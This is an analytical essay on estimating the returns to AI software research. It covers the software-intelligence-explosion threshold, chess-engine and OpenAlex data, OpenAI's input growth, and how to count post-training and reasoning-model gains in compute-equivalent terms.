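# Counting post-training and reasoning gains in estimates of the returns to AI software research

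## The feedback parameter and the pretraining data behind its published estimates

AI developers improve their systems by using more computing power, or "compute", and by finding better algorithms, data and training methods that get better results from the same compute. The second kind of improvement is called software progress. Human researchers have produced most of it so far, with growing help from AI systems.

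If AI systems took over that research, better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, and those researchers would improve the software again. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work than the last. If the feedback outweighs this rising difficulty, progress speeds up even without more chips, which is called a software intelligence explosion. Progress fades if the difficulty is greater. The returns to software research, written r, measure this balance as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

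### A toy case of fading and acceleration

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the loop with an invented example. One AI researcher runs on a fixed stock of chips and writes one paper a month, where a "paper" stands for a unit of progress. Each time enough papers accumulate, the software doubles in efficiency, and the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

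Say the first doubling of efficiency takes 2 papers, the next takes 6 and the one after that 18. One researcher needs 2 months for the first batch. Two researchers then need 3 months for their 6 papers, and four researchers need 4.5 months for their 18. The software keeps improving, but each doubling takes half as long again as the one before. Now change only the number of papers, to 2, 3 and 4.5. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month, each three quarters as long as the last, and on paper infinitely many of them fit into the first 8 months. (Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to slow progress well before infinity, though they are very unsure where those limits lie.)

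Ideas get harder to find in both versions. The workforce has just doubled, so the difference is whether the work needed for the next doubling grows by more or less than a factor of two.

To calculate r, suppose that one paper existed before the fading case began. The running total of papers is then 1, 3, 9 and 27, so cumulative research triples with each doubling of software. Tripling is about 1.58 doublings, so r is 1 divided by 1.58, or 0.63. If four papers existed at the start of the accelerating case, the total runs 4, 6, 9 and 13.5. Each doubling of software then takes only 0.58 of a doubling of research, and r is about 1.7. If r were exactly 1, successive doublings of software would need 2, 4 and 8 papers, and each would take 2 months for as long as the pattern held.

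Progress can be fast even when r is below 1, because r determines whether the pace rises or falls, while the amount of progress in the first year depends on the starting pace. Eth and Davidson consider a case where software is doubling every month when AI takes over the research. With an r of 0.7, later doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. With an r of 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

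### The law of motion

The toy case is a simple instance of an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software. All three worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. With E for research effort, the equation reads:

(growth rate of A) = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

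A is software efficiency. For language models, it is usually the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance, so halving that compute doubles A. E is research effort, which an analyst might measure by counting researchers or papers, or by combining labour with compute for experiments. The exponent λ describes how the rate of progress responds to more effort at the same moment. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the rate of progress. If λ is below 1, the rate less than doubles because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another. The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given amount of effort produces. The constant θ sets the scale and does not affect whether growth speeds up.

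The ratio λ/β is r, which matches the definition in terms of doublings. When λ is 1, solving the equation over time shows that A^β grows in proportion to accumulated effort once A is well above its starting level. Doubling accumulated effort then multiplies A by 2^(1/β), which is 1/β doublings. For other values of λ, each doubling of accumulated effort produces λ/β doublings of A, provided that effort grows exponentially.

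The threshold at 1 follows from assuming that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of compute c, so that effort equals c times A. The law of motion then gives A a growth rate of θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β). When λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, every gain in efficiency raises the growth rate, and A reaches infinity in finite time. When λ is smaller than β, every gain lowers the growth rate.

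That derivation assumes that effort rises one for one with A. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the 2024 work, identifies two weaknesses in the derivation. The equation E = cA fits best when A measures how efficiently a trained system runs, since greater efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Much of the data instead measures how efficiently developers can train a system. The derivation also treats thinking as the only input to research. If experiments need compute and better software can't reduce that need, the model overstates the case for acceleration.

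Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, relax the one-for-one assumption. They multiply r, which they call the return to research, by two other elasticities: how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI, and how strongly capability responds to software efficiency. Progress sustains its own acceleration when the product of the three exceeds 1. The threshold for r is therefore 1 only when the other two multiply to 1, as they do in the toy case, where doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues put r at 1 and judge from a rough calculation that the product of all three is currently below 1, though they expect it to rise.

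### Stages of training a language model

Published estimates of r differ a good deal in which software they count, and these differences correspond to the stages of developing a language model.

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Developers track its progress by how well it predicts text it has not seen. Nearly all of the compute for early language models went into this stage. The resulting "base model" continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

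Post-training covers everything after pretraining. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. Eth and Davidson cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turned systems that imitated internet text into assistants that answer questions.

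Reasoning training is a form of post-training, mostly by reinforcement learning, that teaches a model to work through a problem in a long chain of thought before it answers. It raises test-time compute, the compute a model uses while answering. Longer reasoning often improves the answers but always makes the model cost more to run, so part of the benefit of reasoning comes from spending more on running the model.

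Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software. A model trained with twice the compute of its predecessor, using methods three times as efficient, has six times the effective compute. The idea works well for pretraining, where the gain in A is the ratio of the compute used to train two models that predict text equally well. It works less well when new training lets a model do something that no earlier model could do at any affordable price. In such cases, Eth and Davidson count a capability gain as a doubling of software if it raises the AI's total cognitive output as much as doubling efficiency would. This convention is sensible, but applying it still requires measuring the gain in cognitive output.

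### Estimating r from efficiency records and author counts

The quickest estimate of r needs only the yearly growth rates of efficiency, gA, and effort, gE. If both grow exponentially, both sides of the law of motion are constant. The slowdown from rising A must therefore offset the boost from rising effort, so β · gA = λ · gE and r = λ/β = gA/gE. Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method and recommend it only for rough calculations.

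Erdil and colleagues' best case, the open-source chess engine Stockfish, shows how inaccurate it can be to estimate r by dividing growth rates. Stockfish's developers log the effect of each batch of changes on its playing strength. Erdil and colleagues converted strength ratings into efficiency, using the developers' measurements of how much strength extra computing speed adds, and measured effort by the number of tests the developers ran each day. This gave them 255 data points on efficiency. They fitted a version of the law of motion that allows for random jumps, since Stockfish had one in 2020, when its developers introduced a small neural network for judging positions. The fit put λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, for an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. Dividing the growth rates, 55 percent a year for efficiency by 23 percent for tests, would have given 2.4, nearly three times as much.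 This shortcut misleads when λ is small or when the inputs have not grown steadily, and here the error was large enough to move the estimate from below 1, where the feedback loop fades, to above 1, where it is explosive.

The better estimate, 0.83, is also open to doubt. It is not significantly below 1. Developers may also run more tests when the engine looks ready to improve, so effort may depend on expected progress as well as cause progress. Erdil and colleagues found no way to correct for this.

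Few other fields have records like Stockfish's. For each of four others, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of efficiency growth over several years, which they compared with the number of distinct authors with publications on the subject in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. They used Bayesian inference, starting from a broad prior distribution over λ, β and the other unknowns and then checking how far the observed growth narrowed it.

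| Field | Average doubling time of efficiency | r, median (90% interval) | r by dividing growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months, 2012–2022 | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months, 2015–2019 | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) | 1.66 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (SAT) | 2 years, 1997–2018 | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) | 1.51 |

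The vision figure concerns the compute needed for training, while the reinforcement learning figure concerns how much experience a system needs to learn. All four medians are above 1. The same group's estimate for the whole US economy, which repeats earlier work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, is about 0.25. Software research therefore seems to have unusually high returns, though the exact figure is uncertain.

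The intervals are wide because the data are too limited, which more careful statistics would not fix. The law of motion has three unknown parameters, λ, β and θ, and a fourth if it includes random noise. Estimating them takes at least four measurements of efficiency at different dates, but an average growth rate provides only as much information as two. An average doubling time of nine months over a decade is equally consistent with a field in steady state, where r is the ratio of the growth rates, and with one where progress was slowing down or speeding up. These cases imply different values of r.

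Erdil and colleagues chose priors that give r a median of 1 and a 90 percent interval from 0.027 to 37.5, about three orders of magnitude. For computer vision, one observation narrows that interval to a factor of three. But with so little data, the results still depend on how the analyst sets up the prior, and Erdil and colleagues found that their choice of the time scale on which they expected progress to unfold mattered a good deal.

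A longer record does not guarantee a more precise estimate either. The US productivity series had 67 yearly observations, but productivity and research inputs rose almost in parallel, with a correlation of 0.974, so the series gave about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would. This problem affects estimates of the ratio r less than estimates of λ and β. Even so, the data alone gave only weak evidence that the chosen inputs drove productivity at all.

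The published intervals also take the author count as given, so they leave out uncertainty about which authors to count. Counting every author in machine learning, instead of only those who publish on vision, would give slower growth in effort and a higher r, because a narrow field starts from a low base and tends to grow faster than a broad one. An analyst can't tell from a single average growth rate which count is right.

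Other modellers have nonetheless used these estimates. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a default value of 1.25 for the returns to software research, based on Erdil and colleagues' results across several fields, with about an order of magnitude of uncertainty. Epoch AI itself gives most weight to Stockfish because the data are best there. It reads the result as weak evidence against an explosion if AI research resembles improving a chess engine, which is a large assumption. Eth and Davidson rely on computer vision because they consider it closer to the cutting edge of AI.

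### Language models by two routes

Anson Ho, who co-wrote the 2024 survey, and Parker Whitfill estimated r for language models themselves in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI. They made two estimates, each using a different measure of effort, and argued that neither measure was good enough to settle the matter.

For one estimate, they repeated the method of the 2024 work. They counted the papers that OpenAlex files under both natural language processing and deep learning, and compared the count with an average rate of software progress for language models. The median was between 1 and 3, higher than the medians for computer vision and reinforcement learning. The entire 90 percent interval was also above 1, but it overlapped heavily with the intervals for the other two fields.

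Ho and Whitfill give several reasons to distrust this. Paper counts leave out people who train models at companies and publish little. They also leave out ideas from neighbouring fields, such as residual connections, which let signals skip layers of a network and which language model designers took from computer vision. Some of the fitted values of λ are above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress at that moment. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic. They hope the ratio is more reliable than the separate estimates behind it.

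For the other estimate they looked inside a company. They modelled effort as a function of two inputs, labour L and compute for experiments K, and took both from OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. The derivation extends the steady-state argument by one step. Let εK, the compute elasticity, be the percentage rise in effort when compute for experiments rises by one percent. If doubling both inputs doubles effort, the corresponding figure for labour is 1 − εK. Effort then grows at the weighted average of the two input growth rates, and in steady state:

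r = gA / (εK · gK + (1 − εK) · gL)

Here gK and gL are the growth rates of compute and labour. Cunningham and colleagues derive the same form from a more general model. They show that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, each input's weight equals its share of spending, so effort grows at the spend-weighted average of the inputs' growth rates. If a company spends inefficiently, the shares still reflect what it believes about the value of each input.

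Ho and Whitfill used continuous growth rates, the kind that appear in the exponent of e. Their figures were:

- gK ≈ 1.3, from OpenAI's yearly spending on compute. This means a factor of about 3.7 a year.
- gL ≈ 0.85, from its staff numbers, a factor of about 2.3.
- gA ≈ 1.1, from estimates of how fast language models have become cheaper to train, a factor of 3.
- εK ≈ 0.67, from the share of research spending that goes to compute.

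Choosing εK took the most judgement. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute was 59 percent of the total. That figure rises to about 75 percent if one counts only research staff, includes stock-based pay and defines research more broadly. Ho and Whitfill set εK in the middle of this range.

With those numbers the denominator is 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15, and r is 1.1 / 1.15, or about 0.96. The choice of εK hardly matters for this step, because compute and staff grew at rates that are not far apart. At 59 percent r is 0.99, and at 75 percent it is 0.93. (The elasticity matters much more once compute stops growing, since labour then supplies only its own third of the effort and Ho and Whitfill cut r by about a factor of three.)

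The two routes use similar figures for progress and differ mainly in their figures for effort. OpenAI's inputs grew faster than the count of papers, so the company route gives the lower r. Neither is obviously the better measure. OpenAI draws on research from universities and other companies, and a wider count that included academia would show slower growth in effort and therefore a higher r. But outside ideas may be less useful to a frontier developer, because nobody has shown that they work at the largest scale.

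Cunningham and colleagues repeated the company-style calculation in September 2026 with rounder numbers. They assumed that staff and experimental compute both triple every year and that software progress is also threefold a year, which gives an r of exactly 1. Their value for software progress comes from the same source as Ho and Whitfill's 1.1.

### The series behind the 1.1

The pretraining data behind the published estimates come from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The study collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on Wikitext and Penn Treebank, two standard tests of text prediction. It fitted scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the compute used to train it, and added a term for better algorithms over time. Its central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about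 every 8 months.

Halving every eight months is 1.5 halvings a year, or a factor of 2.8 a year. Cunningham and colleagues round this to 3, which gives a growth rate of 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3). Without rounding, the growth rate is 1.04, which would lower the company-based r from 0.96 to 0.90.

The uncertainty matters far more than the rounding. Ho and colleagues gave a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. With OpenAI's input growth held at Ho and Whitfill's estimate, a 5-month halving time gives an r of about 1.4, and a 14-month halving time gives about 0.5. The NeurIPS version of the paper by Ho and colleagues keeps the central estimate of 8 months but widens the range to between 2 and 22 months, now as a 90 percent interval, which gives r values of 3.6 and 0.3. The 0.96 estimate is therefore the middle of a wide range. Even before considering post-training,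 the data are consistent with anything from progress that quickly fades to progress that accelerates sharply.

The trend may also not be steady. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) attribute 72 percent of the pretraining gain at 2023 compute levels, measured in logarithms, to the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one step at a time, to the transformer, the design behind current language models. They attribute most of the rest to one correction in how developers divide compute between the size of the model and the amount of text it reads. An average gain of three times a year is compatible with two large steps and little progress between them. The steady-state formula assumes constant growth, and Stockfish's jump in 2020 illustrates the problem with using it when growth is uneven.

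The same experiments showed that the gain depends on scale. At the small compute budgets the team could test directly, all the innovations together improved efficiency about 8-fold over the LSTM baseline. When the results are extrapolated to 2023 budgets, the switch to the transformer alone accounts for a factor of 352. If better algorithms help mainly in larger training runs, then A partly measures how much compute developers had. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possible reply that developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up, and might have found others if compute had stayed constant.

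The series is meant to measure only pretraining. A score on Wikitext reflects how well a base model predicts text, and Eth and Davidson point out that the 8-month figure therefore leaves out gains from fine-tuning, from prompting (instructions that get a model to work step by step) and from scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools or call on other models). They cite an analysis in which a single such technique often improved performance in a particular domain as much as a fivefold increase in training compute. The figure leaves out reasoning training for the same reason, and also because the series ends in 2023 and the first widely used reasoning models appeared in 2024.

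Leaving out post-training gains biases Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r downward, because their denominator still includes the effort that produced those gains. It contains OpenAI's staff and research compute from 2022 to 2025, and many of those people and chips were working on post-training. The size of the bias depends on how large the missing gains are. Cunningham and colleagues' survey of the evidence reports estimates of 3.5 to 10 times a year for progress across the whole software stack.

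A slightly faster rate of software progress would change the answer. With the OpenAI inputs that Ho and Whitfill give, r reaches 1 if software improves by a factor of 3.2 a year instead of 3.

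## Deciding which software gains count

Post-training gains could easily supply that small difference, so it matters whether they belong in A. In the feedback loop, better software speeds up the next round only by getting more research out of the same chips. The relevant measure is therefore research labour per unit of compute, or how much useful research work a given amount of computing produces.

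Running efficiency raises this output directly, because the developer can run more copies. Eth and Davidson give the example of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-3.5. Training efficiency raises it indirectly, since halving the cost of training a model to a given level adds no researchers until the developer uses the saving. The developer can either train a smaller model that is as good as the old one and cheaper to run, or train a better model on the old budget. A new ability can also raise output without any saving. For example, a base model that learns to follow instructions can take on work, even though it costs as much per word as before.

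### The unit and the threshold

Analysts use different units for these gains. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), software doubles when the same compute can run twice as many parallel copies of an AI. Forethought converts gains in ability or thinking speed into extra copies, much as Eth and Davidson do. In an earlier model of AI takeoff from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, software doubles when developers get twice as much effective compute for training.

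The choice of unit changes the rate of progress by a factor of about two. Forethought assumes that training efficiency, with an allowance for post-training, doubles every 6 months. It assumes a doubling every 3 months when the same progress is measured in parallel copies.

The threshold of r = 1 is exact only when A is running efficiency, and any other choice of A requires a conversion factor. Call it m, the number of times research labour per unit of compute doubles when A doubles once. Effort on fixed chips is then proportional to A^m, and the law of motion becomes:

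(growth rate of A) ∝ A^(m·λ − β)

Progress accelerates when m · r is above 1, which requires an r above 0.5 if m is 2, or above 2 if m is one half. Cunningham and colleagues' condition on the product of three elasticities is equivalent, but splits m into two parts. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 0.96 for r is based on progress in training efficiency. Converted to units of research labour, it could be about 0.5 (if m is one half) or 1.9 (if m is 2), even before any allowance for fixed experimental compute.

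The value of m is one half if developers use better training only to make models smaller. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* derives this from the "Chinchilla" result, a 2022 DeepMind finding that a model's size and the amount of text it trains on should grow in equal proportion. If better software lets a model half the size do the same job, each word takes half as much computation to produce. Training takes only a quarter as much, because the smaller model also needs half as much text. Running efficiency has therefore doubled once while training efficiency has doubled twice. Other improvements, such as a quicker way to do the same calculation, help training and running equally, so m is 1.

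Forethought also estimates r for running efficiency alone. It starts from Erdil and colleagues' 1.4 for computer vision, cuts this to about 1 to convert training efficiency into running efficiency, then raises it to between 1 and 2 to allow for techniques that make a finished model cheaper to run. These include distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, and quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely. So even the narrowest definition of output, which ignores new abilities, must include some work done after pretraining.

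### The case for counting post-training, and the case for keeping it separate

Forethought's main estimate uses a much broader definition of software. It covers algorithms, data, fine-tuning, scaffolding and inference-time techniques like those behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and excludes only additional compute. This is the right definition for a question about automated research, because a company that handed its research to AI systems would use its best reasoning models, with tools and scaffolding. A base model would be of little use for planning experiments or fixing experiment code.

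Counting post-training gains also removes a mismatch in Ho and Whitfill's estimate, which compares pretraining gains with company-wide effort. The alternative is to exclude post-training staff and chips from the measure of effort, but companies rarely publish those figures separately.

The arguments for leaving post-training out, or for reporting it separately, mostly concern measurement. Ho and colleagues estimated pretraining progress from more than 200 public evaluations, but nothing comparable exists for the compute that companies spend on reasoning training. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, relies on OpenAI's statement that its reasoning model o3 used 10 times as much compute as the earlier o1, and on a guess that the gap between o1 and its preview version was similar. Some of o3's improvement therefore came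 from extra compute, which is not software progress. The rest may have come from better methods or data, but outsiders can't tell how large that part was.

A second difficulty is that the gains are concentrated on tasks with checkable answers. The publicly known methods for reasoning training build on a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek about its R1 model, and *Slowdown After 2028* calls them "RL with Verifiable Rewards". The training needs a score for each attempt, and the score is most reliable when a program can check the answer. Redwood Research's evidence comes from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students. On both, o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved on the previous model by about one standard deviation of human contestants' performance.

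Some parts of AI research, such as making code run faster or lowering a model's error, resemble contest problems. Choosing which experiment should get a month of compute is different, because the answer comes late and depends partly on judgement. A developer could still turn this choice into a checkable task, for example by training a model to predict the results of past experiments. Until someone measures how well that works, gains on contest problems probably overstate gains in research labour.

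Post-training may also have steeply diminishing returns when the base model stays the same. Forethought raises this possibility but has no data to settle it. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has some relevant evidence on test-time compute. It found that in every release period, performance stopped improving once models had used a certain number of tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. But later models scored higher with the same token budget and could use larger budgets. Later models often have newer base models too, so this pattern doesn't show how much post-training could improve an old one.

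These problems make the post-training gains uncertain, but leaving the gains out means assuming they are zero, which the evidence rules out. It is better to include them in the main estimate and give the pretraining-only figure next to it, so readers can see how much of r depends on the weaker data.

### Converting training efficiency into research labour

Forethought sets m at about 2 for training efficiency. If better algorithms double training efficiency and the developer keeps the same budget, the next model is trained with twice the effective compute. The model is more capable, and each unit of compute spent running it produces more output. Let N be the number of times that output doubles. If the developer had instead bought twice the compute, the model would also have grown by a factor of √2 and needed √2 times as much compute to run. Avoiding that increase is worth another half a doubling,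 so m = N + 0.5.

As evidence for N, Forethought estimates m at about 1.7 from toy machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. It gives the experiments more weight and settles on 2.

The lower number comes from an experiment in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), in which systems play Hex by looking ahead through possible moves before choosing one. They can play better with more training or a larger search at each move. On a 9×9 board, training with 10 times as much compute cut the test-time compute needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15. That makes N equal to log 15 / log 10, or about 1.2, and m about 1.7. Even in Hex, this exchange of training for search stops once the search has shrunk to a single position.

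Other techniques have other exchange rates. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, compared several of them:

- Changing a model's size and the amount of training data saves a factor of 5 in running compute for a factor of 16 in training compute, so N is about 0.6.
- Pruning, which removes parts of a trained network, saves a factor of 10 in running compute for a factor of 5 in training, so N is about 1.4.
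- Searching ahead, as in Hex, gives an N of about 1.6 when performance is low, and the exchange reverses when performance is high.

MIRI's figure for language models is also about 1.4, since cutting training compute by a factor of 10 takes about 25 times more running compute. Adding the half to each of these gives an m between about 1.1 and 2.1, so Forethought's 2 is near the top of the range the machine evidence supports. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* points out that these rates hold only over a limited range, often a few factors of 10.

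Estimates based on people depend on two guesses: how much extra training compute increases ability, and how much more work an abler researcher gets done. In Redwood Research's essay, estimates of the first vary widely. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5 on exams that people take, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute, which suggests roughly one standard deviation per factor of 10. The relation between brain size and IQ suggests 2 to 6 standard deviations per factor of 10. On the second guess, the best research scientists at an AI company seem far more productive than the median one, according to the essay. Whether output keeps rising as steeply beyond the best humans is unknown.

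Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, got a lower exponent of about 1.1 by starting from running costs. He guessed that an advance that doubles training efficiency is about as hard to find as one that makes a model 2.4 times cheaper to run. The cheaper model would also be about 1.3 times faster. He raised the number of extra copies to the power 0.7, because people or AI systems working in parallel get in one another's way. Together these assumptions give almost exactly twice as much labour, an exponent of 1, and he added a little for improvements in speed and ability. The result depends heavily on the starting guess, because he considered any exponent from 0.5 to 2 plausible for running costs (his 2.4 corresponds to 1.25), and the same arithmetic then gives anything from 0.4 to 1.6.

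Part of the gap between 1.1 and 2 arises because Greenblatt measures labour by how fast a fixed team works, while Forethought counts parallel copies. Under his discount for parallel work, doubling the copies is equivalent to only a 1.6-fold speed-up, so 1.1 doublings of speed equal about 1.6 doublings of copies. Using the 1.1 without applying the same discount to the growth in human researchers makes r too low. The rest of the gap comes from ability, which Greenblatt had given little weight. He moved towards 2 after discussing the question with Davidson.

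Redwood Research's essay suggests that 10 times more effective compute could provide 3 times as many copies, each 1.25 times faster and about 1.2 standard deviations more able. The extra copies and speed give 3.75 times as much work. An m of 2 implies 100 times as much work, so the gain in ability would have to account for the remaining factor of about 27. That may be reasonable for research, where ability seems to matter so much, but it is a judgement about the value of talent that no experiment on AI systems has tested.

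### Counting a capability gain twice

The conversion applies only to gains in units of training compute. Suppose that after an improvement, the same chips complete 4 times as many research tasks of equal quality. Research labour has then doubled twice, and no conversion is needed. Applying the conversion factor of 2 would give 4 doublings, or 16 times as much labour. That would count the value of greater capability twice, because the factor is meant to add that value and the task count already includes it.

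The same mistake is harder to spot with a benchmark. An analyst who turns a higher score into an equivalent increase in pretraining compute has a compute-equivalent gain and can legitimately convert it to labour. An analyst who instead turns the score directly into the number of weaker copies that would do as well has already made that conversion.

Even a compute-equivalent gain has to be counted carefully, because m includes the half doubling for a model that still takes little compute to run. That half doubling applies when an improvement leaves the length of the model's answers unchanged, but reasoning training makes them much longer.

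### A reasoning model that leaves room for fewer copies

Suppose a reasoning model performs as well as an ordinary model with 10 times more pretraining compute. It is the same size as the model it was trained from, so each token takes the same compute to generate, but it writes 10 to 20 times as many tokens per task. The same chips can therefore run only a tenth to a twentieth as many copies if each copy must finish tasks at the old pace.

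The better model is worth 10^m copies of the old one before the extra tokens, and dividing by the increase in tokens gives the change in research labour:

| m | Value of one better copy, in old copies | Research labour with 10 times the tokens | Research labour with 20 times the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 13 | 1.3 times as much | 0.6 times as much |
| 1.7 | 50 | 5 times | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 100 | 10 times | 5 times |
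| 2.5 | 316 | 32 times | 16 times |

Labour rises if m is above 1 when the model writes 10 times as many tokens, or above 1.3 when it writes 20 times as many. With Forethought's m of 2, the gain is large in both cases, but it is a tenth to a twentieth of what an analyst would report without accounting for the extra tokens. At the low end of the exchange rates, the reasoning model would do less research on the same chips than the model it replaced.

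A developer could avoid that loss by keeping the old model for easy work and using long reasoning only where it is worth the extra compute, so the worst outcome in practice is a small gain. But the loss shows why a high score alone is weak evidence of more research labour. Eth and Davidson describe an extreme case, in which the first AI systems able to do all AI research must think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand experts, at least until later software reduced the compute this thinking needs.

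The result also depends on the task. MIRI found that larger models gain more from each extra token on harder and longer tasks, while smaller models gain more on easier ones. A reasoning model that performs as well on short problems as a model with 10 times more pretraining compute may therefore match a smaller increase in compute on a research project lasting weeks. The opposite problem arises when the old model can't do a task at all, because no number of old copies is then equivalent to one new copy and the exchange rate in the table has no meaning. An estimate needs a stated rule for such tasks, and the simplest is to report them separately.

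A fair comparison would also give the old model the same compute. Instead of one long attempt, it could make 10 short ones and submit the best. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this as a baseline for AI agents and measures performance in Elo points, a rating scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. The best of 10 equally good attempts beats one further attempt 10 times out of 11, or odds of 10 to 1. Repeated attempts alone therefore gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in compute, provided that someone can pick out the best attempt. If a longer run gains less than that, the compute would have been better used for independent attempts.

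An estimate of r that includes post-training should therefore state:

- Which output it measures: training efficiency, running efficiency or research labour. If it converts one into another, it should give the value of m and the evidence for it, and measure research effort in matching units.
- Which tasks the gains come from, and why gains on those tasks should carry over to AI research.
- How it treats test-time compute, including how many more tokens the new model uses per task and whether the comparison gives the old model the same budget.

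## Sizing the gain from reasoning training

Few people have measured how much post-training improves a language model. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) lists two worked-out estimates, plus an informal guess from the AI company Anthropic. One estimate, from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), covers techniques such as prompting and tool use. The other, from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg, 2025), covers reasoning training. Both express the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain.

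### From a benchmark score to a multiple of compute

Davidson and colleagues define the gain from a new technique as C′/C. Here C is the compute used to train a model before the technique is applied, and C′ is the compute that a model without the technique would need to match the first model's score with it. Both models should divide their compute well between size and training text, so that neither uses more compute than its score requires.

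For reasoning models, Ho and Berg calculated this in four steps:

1. Collect ordinary models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series, with each model's pretraining compute and its score on a benchmark.
2. Fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, from pretraining compute to score.
3. Pair a reasoning model with the ordinary model it probably came from. Read off the curve how much compute an ordinary model would need to match the reasoning model's score.
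4. Divide that figure by the compute of the ordinary model in the pair.

Suppose that ordinary models trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute score 20, 40 and 60 percent. The reasoning version of the 10-unit model scores 60 percent. An ordinary model would need 100 units to match it, so the gain is equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute.

### A factor of about ten

Ho and Berg estimated a gain of about 9 for o1 at its high reasoning setting over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. They repeated the calculation on two mathematics benchmarks, MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, and with o1-preview, o1 at its medium setting and o3. They thought these reasoning models had most likely used less than 20 percent more training compute than GPT-4o, so extra training compute explains very little of the gain.

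Ho and Berg also compared two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking", and users can limit how many tokens it uses for thinking. The results were similar to those for OpenAI's models. Across both companies' models, the gains ranged from 1 (no gain) to 100, with a central value of about 10.

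The same Claude model runs with and without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could also separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking. They divided the gain with extended thinking by the gain without it and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. The contributions multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3 from each.

They could not extend the work much further because Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few data points for a curve, Llama had no clear reasoning model, and Google's Gemini had no compute estimates. DeepSeek posed a further problem because its ordinary model, V3, had learned partly from the outputs of an earlier version of its reasoning model, R1. The tenfold figure therefore describes the first reasoning models of two companies.

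Ho and Berg thought the gain was plausibly larger than the transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues' later figure of 352 for the transformer at 2023 compute levels suggests the opposite, though it is a long extrapolation from small experiments.

Ho and Berg compared the average scores of reasoning and ordinary models on every benchmark in Epoch AI's collection that had results for a pair. The reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10 percent of the benchmarks, and scored more than 5 percentage points higher on most of the others. Two benchmarks with little improvement were GeoBench, a test of identifying where photographs were taken, and a test of creative fiction. But several reasoning models beat the larger GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of open-ended creative answers.

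### Which way the errors push

Ho and Berg had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. Their least certain pair is GPT-4o and o3, because o3 may have come from the newer GPT-4.1. If the real starting point was better than the assumed one, the estimate includes earlier improvements and overstates the gain from reasoning training. The Claude comparison has the same weakness, because it relies on Anthropic's description of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the upgrade may have included more than reasoning training.

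The fitted curve also mixes extra compute with better software, because the larger models in a family are usually newer. If each model in the example above also used algorithms 3 times as efficient as its predecessor's, a model with the 10-unit model's algorithms would need 300 units to score 60 percent. Reasoning training would then be worth a factor of 30, but the method would still give 10. Ho and Berg acknowledge that this could make their estimate too low.

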